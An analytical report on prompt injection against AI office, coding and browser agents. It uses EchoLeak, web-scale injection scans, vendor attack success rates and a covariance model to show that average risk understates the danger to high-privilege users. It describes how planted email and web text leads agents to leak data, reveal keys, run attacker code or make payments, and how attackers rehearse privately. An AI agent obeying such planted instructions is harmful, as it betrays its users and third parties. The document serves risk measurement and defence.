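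The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing planted text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email as background material and pass confidential data to the attacker. InstaTunnel's *Prompt-to-Insider Threat* (2026) calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything, and reports that it scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. More than 10,000 businesses used Copilot.

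EchoLeak would have let an attacker target a specific person with only that person's email address. The attacker's gain depended on which documents the recipient could open, so an executive would have been a better target than most employees. But EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it isn't evidence of whom criminals would have chosen.

A job title is also an imperfect guide to what an office agent can reach. The Next Web mentions a separate test in which an email agent gave away keys to Amazon's cloud service. These keys are meant for developers, but people send them by email, and an agent that can search old mail can find them. A senior engineer's assistant may have nothing of interest in her own documents but still have a dozen passwords in her inbox.

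The strongest evidence that criminals choose targets by job is the October 2026 campaign that sent fake invoices with invisible instructions, mostly to financial controllers. The attackers plainly selected people who handle payments, but it is less clear that they selected them because of their agents. Criminals had long sent fake invoices to people who could pay. Once they have a list of financial controllers, adding hidden text for an agent takes almost no extra work, and the email may still deceive the human reader if no agent reads it.

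If other criminals work the same way, attacks on office agents will follow the pattern of ordinary email fraud, and the chief financial officer's agent will receive many more of them than a typical employee's. This is a reasonable guess, but one campaign is not enough to confirm it. There is less evidence about attacks on executives, and it comes mainly from researchers' tests, such as one by OpenAI in which an agent sent a resignation to the chief executive.

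Banks can sometimes stop or recall a transfer if the company reports it quickly, so an agent that hides the original email can make the loss permanent. But the company can't undo a leak of confidential documents, such as those setting out the terms of a planned merger.

### What instructions on web pages are aimed at

These cases are individual finds. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched the web systematically to learn how common planted instructions are. Their main source was Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added pages from Censys and Shodan, which scan for computers connected to the internet.

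The researchers collected 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly ways of telling a model to ignore its instructions, and searched every page for them. Many matches were harmless, such as those in articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and kept those that functioned as instructions to an AI system. Of the 31,206 matches, they kept 15,387, which came from 11,722 pages on 2,042 hosts.

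The researchers then sorted the injections by apparent aim. Some have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
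| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secret information | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections are aimed at crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. Site owners usually wrote them. In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injections were the site operator's own content, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. Site owners who want to keep AI companies from copying their articles pose little threat to users such as finance directors.

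A small number of injections target agents with more specialised jobs. The researchers found 48 that promote a job candidate to hiring software, 157 that try to make a system run destructive commands, and the 13 that seek secrets. They identify customer-support agents as the main targets of the last two kinds. These agents may have access to customer data and internal systems, so a successful injection could do serious damage. Together, the three kinds make up at most 1.4% of the total.

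Khodayari and colleagues conclude that people tailor injections to the capabilities and position of the agent. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they inferred both the aim and the target from each injection's wording. An injection that praises a job candidate, for example, is almost by definition meant for hiring software. They showed that some writers have a particular kind of agent in mind, but not that those writers compared several kinds and picked the one with the most valuable access.

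In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a clearer example of an attacker choosing which agent to target. A web page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden text designed to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The attacker chose that agent because it could let the scam through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real review system.

The study searched for phrases about ignoring instructions, which finds blunt attacks but misses an email-style text that describes a plausible business procedure and never mentions instructions. The finding that 99% of the injections directly override the model's task is therefore partly a result of this search method. The better an attacker tailors a text to one kind of user, the less likely the search is to detect it.

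A separate Google scan of Common Crawl has a similar weakness, because it also began by searching for typical phrases. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and some appeared to be experiments by website authors. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very low level.

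Most of the injections in the April study also failed when the researchers tested them. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injections most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its original structure, models followed them in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. The trials measured whether the injections distorted a summary, so they don't show how often an agent with payment tools or a command line would do something harmful.

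### People, jobs and places

In the criminal cases, whoever wrote the AGENTS.md file selected victims by the software they used, the attackers behind the fake Python library by what the victims' agents were searching for, and the senders of the fake invoices by the victims' jobs. None of these cases shows that an attacker studied one named person and wrote an injection for that person's agent. Agentjacking, the Azure DevOps flaw and EchoLeak show that an attacker could target a single organisation, reviewer or employee, but researchers found all three.

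Public evidence probably over-represents untargeted attacks. Google and university researchers can scan the web for planted pages, but an email to one finance director is likely to reach only her company and its mail filter. If the attack succeeds, the company may not notice, or may prefer not to publish the details. A shortage of documented attacks on named people is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

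Estimating a user's exposure also requires a count of the attacks that reach each user's agent in a year, which none of these sources provides. Khodayari and colleagues count injections, pages and hosts. Tenet counts organisations that an attacker could reach, and Forever counts customers who start agents in a risky folder.

A user's risk can't be calculated simply from the average rate of injections across the web, which is too high for some users and far too low for others. In Common Crawl, the April study found injections on about 8 pages in every million. An agent that opened 10,000 random pages a year would encounter one about every 12 years, and it would probably be a copyright notice or a prank. But agents don't open pages at random. A developer's agent that searches for help with a particular error may go straight to a page that an attacker wrote to match that search, and could encounter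 a serious attack on its first day.

Companies that filter email could measure exposure properly by counting hidden instructions per mailbox and breaking the count down by job, as Barracuda has done for phishing. Companies that supply agents could do so by counting how often each user's agent opens a page or file containing a known injection. Either count would miss attacks that nobody recognises, but it would allow a comparison between, for example, financial controllers and interns.

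Even an accurate count of attacks could miss some of the danger to high-privilege users, because attackers can choose whom to exploit after the initial attack. Suppose a malicious skill file collects keys from 1,000 developers. The attacker can automatically check which keys give access to large companies' systems, use those and ignore the rest. A count per user would show no targeting, because all 1,000 developers received the same attack, but nearly all the serious losses would fall on the few whose keys the attacker used.

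## What does a success rate per attempt mean for someone attacked again and again?

Nobody has published a count of the attacks that reach each user's agent, but developers do measure how often attacks succeed, and they often report this as a rate per attempt. If the rate is 1%, someone who receives fifty attacks a year may face a much larger chance that at least one works. How much larger depends on how similar the attacks are and on what the developer counted as an attempt.

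### How developers test an agent

Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new Claude model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, covers three kinds of agent: one that writes code, one that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and one that works in a web browser.

Each test consists of scenarios that specify the user's request, the agent's tools and the harm the attacker wants, such as forwarding internal messages to an outsider.

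Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error and draws on human testers' ideas. Professional testers wrote the attacks for the browser test. Anthropic prefers attackers that adapt, because a model can resist every attack on a fixed list and still fail against a new one. The attempt budget, or number of tries per scenario, was 200 with Shade and 10 in the browser test.

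Developers also choose whether to switch on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's "probes" inspect the output of the agent's tools and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Its "auto mode" adds a second program to block actions that look dangerous. Both rely on statistical judgement, so they can be wrong, unlike a deterministic restriction.

These are the results for Opus 5 when the model reasons at length before acting:

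| Test | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 (probes) |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 (probes) |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

In the coding test, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeeded, but with 200 tries the attacker broke about a third of the scenarios. A developer could truthfully report either figure as "the attack success rate".

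### From one attempt to fifty

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Attempts are independent if the result of one reveals nothing about the results of the others. In that case, the chance that all of k attempts fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, and the rest is the chance that at least one succeeds:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

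With a success rate of 1% per attempt, the formula gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

Fifty attempts is realistic for ordinary phishing, since Barracuda found that the average chief executive receives 57 phishing emails a year. Few of those emails contain instructions for an agent, but if they all did, and the agent followed the instructions in 1% of them, the chief executive would have a 44% chance of at least one successful attack in a year.

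The expected number of successes, which the expected-loss calculation uses, is k × p. For 50 attempts at 1% it is 0.5, which is higher than the 39.5% chance of at least one success because some users are successfully attacked more than once. The expected number is suitable when losses add up, as with a series of small payments, while the chance of at least one success is suitable when the loss can happen only once, as with the theft of everything in a cryptocurrency wallet.

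By the same formula, keeping the yearly chance of a successful attack below 1% for a user attacked 50 times a year requires a success rate below about 1 in 5,000 per attempt. For a user attacked once a year, a rate below 1 in 100 is enough.

### Where the formula fails

In February 2026, Anthropic published tests of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. According to the blog SuperAlign, which reproduces the results, a single attempt against the computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When the attacker had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If the attempts were independent, the rate for 200 attempts without safeguards would be almost exactly 100%.

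The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and breaking 11 of them gives a success rate of 78.6%. If attacks worked on 22.7% of attempts in 11 scenarios and never in the other three, the average over all 14 would be 17.8%, and 200 attempts would break only the 11 weak scenarios. Both results match the published figures. The real rates surely varied more than this.

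Other published results also fall short of the formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 in this table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's July system card:

| Model and test | One attempt | Budget | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
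| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at 10 attempts and badly wrong at 100. The first few attempts succeed in the weak scenarios, so later ones are mostly made in scenarios where an attack was never likely to succeed. Applying the formula to the average rate gives too high an answer whenever success rates differ between scenarios but stay constant within each.

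Some users can face a much higher risk than the average success rate implies. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in the same scenario. That is about 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 succeeded. If a user's daily work resembles the weak scenario, 10 independent attacks at 7.5% each have a 54% chance of at least one success, and 50 attacks have a 98% chance. At the average rate of 0.54%, those chances would be 5% and 24%. For a user whose work resembles one of the other 13 scenarios, the average is probably too high.

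The formula with the average rate is a fair approximation when attacks are spread over many situations, such as when fifty unconnected criminals each send an invoice, a calendar invitation or a shared file. If one attacker keeps targeting the same weekly task, such as paying suppliers, the success rate for that task matters instead. Depending on that rate, the user is either fairly safe or likely to be compromised before long, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

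Attempts within one scenario may not be independent either. If an attacker sends fifty versions of the same trick and the model recognises it, all of them will probably fail, so the formula overestimates the chance of success. The formula underestimates that chance when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are better than the first.

### What developers report for their latest models

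In the same system card, Anthropic reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Competition participants searched 28 scenarios for attacks that would cause irreversible harm, such as stolen data or unintended payments. The benchmark uses 1,130 of those attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

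A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any difference in safeguards would favour the other models.

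If the 28 scenarios count equally, a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts could mean a 2.0% chance in every scenario, or a 56% chance in one and zero in the other 27. In the second case, a finance director would want to know whether the weak scenario involves payments.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5's successor, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 supports this, reporting that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test covered. But the card adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that this weakness concerns text that users paste themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the same problem and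 recommends marking pasted text.

The reservation matters for people who handle other people's messages. If a stranger's email contains an injection, an executive's assistant who pastes it into a chat and asks for a reply delivers the attack to the model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic defines prompt injection as instructions hidden in what an agent's tools return. A test built on that definition leaves out pasted text, and probes that inspect only tool results may miss it too. A model can therefore improve on every listed test and still become more dangerous for someone who works this way.

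Newer or more capable models are not always more robust. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat easier to attack than Opus 4.7 until it added safeguards. In the July browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as more capable overall than Opus 5, in 71 of 129 scenarios, but against the smaller Sonnet 5 in only 9.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published robustness scores of 97.13% against indirect prompt injection and 99.99% against direct attacks on how the model prioritizes instructions. The failure rate for indirect injection, 2.87%, is 287 times the 0.01% rate for direct attacks. The 97.13% score can't be compared with Anthropic's rate for one attempt or for fifteen unless we know how many attempts it reflects.

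A comparison that includes Google's latest models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. For PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, it took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. These are some of the results, with all models at medium effort:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
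|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | 1.4–7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |

Fable 5.2 is the generally available version of the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It does no better here than Opus 5 from July. Gemini 4 Carbon does better than both. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap too much to rank those two with confidence.

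PromptArmor and Gray Swan both find Opus 5 more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but their failure rates differ widely. Opus 5 fails in 10.0% of PromptArmor's cases, while in Gray Swan's it fails in only 2.0% even after 15 attempts. The two benchmarks use different scenarios, attacks and counting methods. A buyer can use either one to compare models, but can't use either to predict how often attacks on a particular finance director's inbox would succeed.

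### What zero successes prove

Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this "a big deal", given OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. This result reflects the model and its safeguards together. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios, or 15 when the model did not reason at length first.

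Zero successes in a test don't prove that the true rate is zero, but they do limit how high it can plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since with any higher rate a clean result would be a surprise. For large n it is very close to a simple fraction:

95% upper limit after zero successes ≈ 3 ÷ n

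For 129 scenarios the limit is 2.3%, so the result is compatible with both a perfect defence and one that fails in about one scenario in 43.

The attackers had ten tries at each scenario, so the 2.3% limit is on the share of scenarios that such an attacker could break within ten tries. Attempts on the same scenario are too alike to count as independent trials, so the 1,290 attempts do not justify a lower limit of 0.23% per attempt. In the run without safeguards, for example, the roughly 48 successful attempts were all in 11 scenarios.

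A limit of 2.3% is not very reassuring for someone attacked repeatedly. If fifty attackers each picked a different scenario and tried it ten times, a 2.3% rate would give them a 69% chance of at least one success. The true chance may be far lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to show it. A developer would need about 15,000 independent scenarios without a single successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% for the same fifty attackers.

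The calculation also wrongly assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks users will face. Anthropic selected browser scenarios in which the agent always sees the planted text, which makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing. But testers cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and real attackers look for those.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. He built a website that led the model to run his code through its own reasonable steps towards summarising a page, without ever telling it to do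 anything harmful.

By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of 4.2% on the success rate. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so Rehberger's result doesn't contradict it. His sample was small, so his 60% to 80% success rate is imprecise, but even a few successes show that a skilled attacker's true success rate against the agent was not close to zero.

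### The test attacker and the real one

Anthropic says the assumptions in its adaptive tests are deliberately permissive. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try each one many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim's agent is set up and risks detection with every attempt. On this view, the published rates overstate the danger.

This is probably right for untargeted attacks. Someone who plants a single text on a public website doesn't know which agents will read it, what their users have asked for or why an attempt failed. A rate measured with 200 well-informed attempts per scenario is a poor estimate of such an attacker's chance of success on any one visit.

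A targeted attacker differs from the test attacker in several ways, and some of them make the attack more likely to work:

| | Attacker in the test | Attacker who has chosen a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | Up to 200 per scenario | Perhaps a few before someone notices |
| Feedback | Learns whether each attempt worked | May see only that money or data arrives, or that nothing happens |
| The agent's set-up | Can practise on the scenario itself | Has to guess the tools, settings and safeguards |
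| The victim | An invented user with a set request | A real person, whose suppliers, colleagues and habits the attacker can study |

An attacker who knows the victim can succeed with fewer attempts, because that knowledge helps the attacker match the message to the agent's task, as in the email that succeeded against ChatGPT 50% of the time. But none of the system card tests compares a generic attack with one prepared for a known person, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

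The attacker can also practise in private. Most office and coding agents are commercial products, so an attacker can subscribe to the same one, build a mailbox that resembles the victim's and make hundreds of attempts. The victim then receives only the version that worked best. Outsiders can find weaknesses this way quickly. VentureBeat reports that within days of the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, researchers at PromptArmor found a way to steal users' confidential files through it.

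The relevant published figure depends on whether the attacker has tested the attack beforehand. An attacker who sends an untested text faces roughly the rate per attempt, which was 3.70% for Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards. For an attacker who has already found a weak scenario, the better guide is the rate in the 11 scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded, which was about 48 of 110 attempts, or 44%. At that rate, three independent messages have an 82% chance of at least one success.

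Those figures are for a model without the safeguards that Claude Cowork always has. The attacker's private copy also never matches the victim's agent exactly. The victim's company may have removed a tool, added a filter or changed the agent's instructions, and the developer may update the model between the practice and the attack. Each difference lowers the chance that a practised attack still works. A victim whose company keeps the standard settings has less of this protection.

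## Does averaging over all users misstate the risk?

Developers usually publish one attack success rate for everyone who uses an agent. Multiplying that rate by the average number of attacks and the average loss underestimates the risk if attackers most often target the users with the most to lose.

### What multiplying averages leaves out

Let q be the chance that at least one attack on a user succeeds in a year, and L the loss if that happens. Assuming the loss can happen only once a year, the user's expected loss is q × L. The correct average over all users comes from working out q × L for each of them and averaging the results. The shortcut is to average q, average L and multiply the two. The answers differ by a quantity called the covariance:

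mean of (q × L) = (mean of q × mean of L) + covariance of q and L

To see why, write each user's q as the mean plus a deviation d, and each user's L as the mean plus a deviation e. Multiplying these out gives:

q × L = (mean q × mean L) + (mean q × e) + (mean L × d) + (d × e)

Over the whole population, d and e each average zero, so the two middle terms disappear. This leaves the shortcut's answer plus the average of d × e, which is the covariance. The covariance is zero if the chance of a successful attack is unrelated to the loss, and positive if people who would lose more also tend to be more likely to be successfully attacked.

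*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised American methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorists because they multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence while ignoring correlations between them. The expected-loss calculation for agents multiplies the same three terms. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that the correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of risks, so a defender who relies on it may protect the wrong target first.

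There is an economic reason to expect a positive covariance. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, from attacks that require work on each victim. An attacker who does that work has to gain enough to justify it. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, such an attacker needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few people, and ignores nearly everyone else.

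But finding those people is hard. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off. By Herley's calculation, the attacker then needs a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. The job title "financial controller" might be good enough, but there is usually no public list of people who own cryptocurrency. Attackers also care about their own gain, which can differ from the victim's loss. A leaked merger plan might cost a company millions and earn the thief very little. The covariance is therefore probably larger for people whose job titles show that they control payments than for people whose wealth is private.

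### A population of one million

In this invented example, an agent has a million users, and each attack attempt on a user succeeds 1% of the time. Most users seldom face an attempt and have little to lose, while a small group faces about one a week and has a lot to lose. The chances of a successful attack come from the formula for repeated attempts.

| | Majority | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
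| Users | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attempts per user per year | 0.1 | 50 | 0.15 on average |
| Yearly chance of at least one success | 0.10% | 39.5% | 0.14% on average |
| Loss per victim | $200 | $500,000 | about $700 on average |
| Expected victims per year | 1,004 | 395 | 1,399 |
| Expected total loss per year | $0.2 million | $197.5 million | about $198 million |

Multiplying the average chance by the average loss gives about $0.98 per user, or about $1 million in total. The true average is $197.70 per user, about 200 times as high, and nearly all of it is the covariance between chance and loss.

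The result also holds when losses are much smaller than half a million dollars. If each victim in the small group lost only $5,000, the true total would be about $2.2 million, and the group would still bear about 91% of it. Multiplying averages would give about $0.3 million.

The example may also overstate the gap in exposure, since the small group faces 500 times as many attempts per person as the majority. Barracuda's phishing counts suggest that chief executives receive about 14 times as many attempts as the average mailbox. With that ratio and the original losses, the true total would be about $7.2 million, still ten times the $0.7 million that multiplying averages would give.

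It can also lead a developer to choose the worse of two defences. Suppose one defence halves the success rate per attempt for everyone, and another stops every attack on the small group but does nothing for the majority. If attackers don't change their behaviour, the results are:

| | Estimate from multiplied averages | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the success rate for everyone | $0.5 million | $111 million |
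| Fully protect the small group | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |

The shortcut favours the first defence because it prevents more successful attacks. The second prevents fewer, but they are the expensive ones.

### Rare targets hardly appear in ordinary traffic

An analyst who avoids this mistake still has to find out how often attackers target the small group and how much its members lose. Ordinary data include few of these people. A random sample of 1,000 users from the example would include one on average, but it would have a 37% chance of including none. The analyst would estimate a total loss of $0.2 million from a sample with none and $395 million from a sample with two. Records of past losses are even less reliable, because a year's records for 1,000 users would include no large loss about two times in three.

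A bigger sample would solve this problem, but only if the data came from places where targeted attacks appear. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their web scan, so the scan mostly recorded text that people reuse on many pages, not text prepared for one person.

The size of losses is also hard to estimate, because cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous losses make up much of the total. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that 85% of events recorded between 2008 and 2020 cost less than $2 million, but 1.4% cost over $100 million and 0.17% over $1 billion. The billion-dollar events alone add at least $1.7 million to the average cost of an event, but a random sample of 100 events would have an 84% chance of including no billion-dollar events.

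Some distributions have such heavy tails that the average never settles, even as more data are added. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's personal details each data breach exposed. The chance of a breach of at least size V was proportional to 1/V^0.7, so breaches ten times as large were only about five times as rare. Larger breaches therefore contributed more to the total than smaller ones, and the average would keep rising as new record breaches occurred. The data are old and count exposed identities rather than financial losses.

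Newer studies of financial losses from cyber incidents disagree about whether the mean loss is finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that some types of company loss fit distributions with no finite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a heavy tail but a finite mean, which insurers need to set a price. Both results may be right, because the studies used different records. For the users of one agent, the mean must be finite, since the people affected can't lose more than they have. But an estimate from a modest sample can still miss most of the total loss.

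Cryptocurrency thefts show the same pattern. According to an analysis by the research company Chainalysis, republished by Asia Times, three hacks accounted for 69% of cryptocurrency services' losses in 2025, and the largest hack was over 1,000 times the size of the median one. Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT* counted 224 hacks in the first half of 2026, of which three caused 63.9% of the losses. Few or none of these hacks involved prompt injection, so they are evidence only of how unevenly losses fall where attackers can steal large sums at once.

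### A correct total can hide who bears it

Suppose the developer has good data on both groups and correctly reports an expected loss of $198 million, or $198 per user. Hardly anyone could use this figure to judge their own risk, because the expected loss is about 20 cents for a user in the majority and about $197,000 for a user in the small group. An executive who saw the average chance of 0.14% would be reassured, even though their own chance was 39.5%. This is why some safety fields limit the risk to each individual as well as the total risk.

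Losses can be very uneven even without covariance. If attackers chose targets at random and everyone faced 0.15 attempts a year, multiplying averages would give the right total of about $1.05 million. The small group would still bear 71% of it, because its members would lose much more in each successful attack.

### When an average is the right figure

An average over all users is the right measure when the question is about total harm, provided the analyst weights each group's expected loss per person by the number of people in it. An insurer that covers all one million users needs to know that claims will average $198 per user, whoever makes them. A government comparing prompt injection with other kinds of crime also needs the total.

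Even multiplying averages gives an accurate estimate of the risk from attacks that don't select victims by what they have to lose. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a mass attack has to be profitable across everyone it reaches. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost more than the information is worth. The fake Python library that asked coding agents for $3 is a mass attack. It took the same amount from any agent that paid, so the average chance of paying was enough to predict the total.

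The best argument for concentrating on the average user is that small losses add up. In the example, 72% of the victims belong to the majority, whose members each face little risk. Epidemiologists call this pattern in medicine the prevention paradox. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a group of people for 29 years and concluded that most future dementia cases will arise among people at normal risk. Programmes that help only high-risk people are therefore unlikely to reduce the number of cases much. But as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes, whether to concentrate on high-risk people depends on how the risk is distributed.

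Dementia seriously harms anyone who develops it, whereas losses from prompt injection vary enormously from victim to victim. Counting victims therefore makes the majority look more important than counting dollars does. In the example, the majority would bear more than half of the losses only if victims in the small group each lost less than about $508.

Ordinary users can also lose more in total than the heavily attacked group if there are enough of them. With a billion ordinary users and the same 1,000 heavily attacked ones, the ordinary users would lose about $201 million a year, slightly more than the small group. The small group would not necessarily grow with the public, because the number of attackers limits how many people they can target individually. Herley points out that even two million cybercriminals would be outnumbered 1,000 to one by two billion internet users.

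Real losses show both patterns. Thieves took $713 million from at least 80,000 individual cryptocurrency holders in 2025, according to data republished by Asia Times. That is at most about $8,900 per person on average, but the total is nearly half of the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in the largest hack. Business email compromise shows the opposite pattern, with far fewer complaints to the FBI than ordinary phishing but far higher total losses.

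AI may also make it worthwhile to attack ordinary people individually. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have had to choose between a few carefully prepared attacks and many crude ones, and that language models could remove the need to choose. In one experiment, a language model searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found over 600 passwords, with over 95% of its results correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. The model cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but the researchers expected the model's cost to fall.

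If tailored attacks became so cheap that everyone in the example faced 50 attempts a year, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right total, $276 million. The majority's share would rise from $0.2 million to $79 million, but the small group would still bear 71% of the total.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

So far L has included only the user's own loss, but many high-privilege users can cause much larger losses to others. Suppose each member of the small group is a developer who would lose $5,000 herself, while the people who run her code would lose a total of $495,000. Counting everyone's losses would raise the total from $2.2 million to $198 million. Surveying more of the agent's users about their own losses would not correct the lower figure, because most of the people harmed do not use the agent. If some do, the analyst must avoid counting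 their losses twice.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping agents against attacks sorted by whether they harm the user, sellers or the shopping platform. For example, a planted review that steers an agent towards one product may leave the buyer with an acceptable purchase while a competing seller loses the sale. Across two agents, each run on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, planted instructions succeeded between 42% and 69% of the time. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users worked in about half of the runs and mostly left the shopping task intact, so a user who checked only whether the right item arrived would notice nothing.

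These success rates are for models from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Even if they do, a single attack success rate would still not distinguish a loss to the user from a loss to a stranger. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the aggregate rate does not give users, sellers or platforms the information they need to protect themselves.

Two attacks from 2017, described in an article reposted on the security mailing list BreachExchange, show how far such harm can spread. In one, attackers tampered with CCleaner, a popular privacy tool, apparently to spy on 12 technology companies. The other was NotPetya, a virus that the American and British governments attributed to Russia and described as an attempt to destabilise Ukraine. It spread to businesses around the world, including the shipping group Maersk and the law firm DLA Piper. Few of the people and businesses affected were the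 attackers' intended targets. A compromised coding agent could cause the same kind of harm if its user maintains widely used software.

### Attackers move between groups

The example also treats 50 attempts a year as fixed for the small group. But exposure depends on what attackers know and how well other people are protected, so it can change even if the user does nothing.

Chainalysis linked a rise in violent robberies of cryptocurrency holders in France to a compromise of tax-agency records, which gave criminals a larger pool of holders to choose from, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). The compromise made the holders' wealth visible without increasing it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) advises people not to talk online about their success with such investments, for the same reason. A similar leak could also give prompt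 injection attackers the list of wealthy users they lack.

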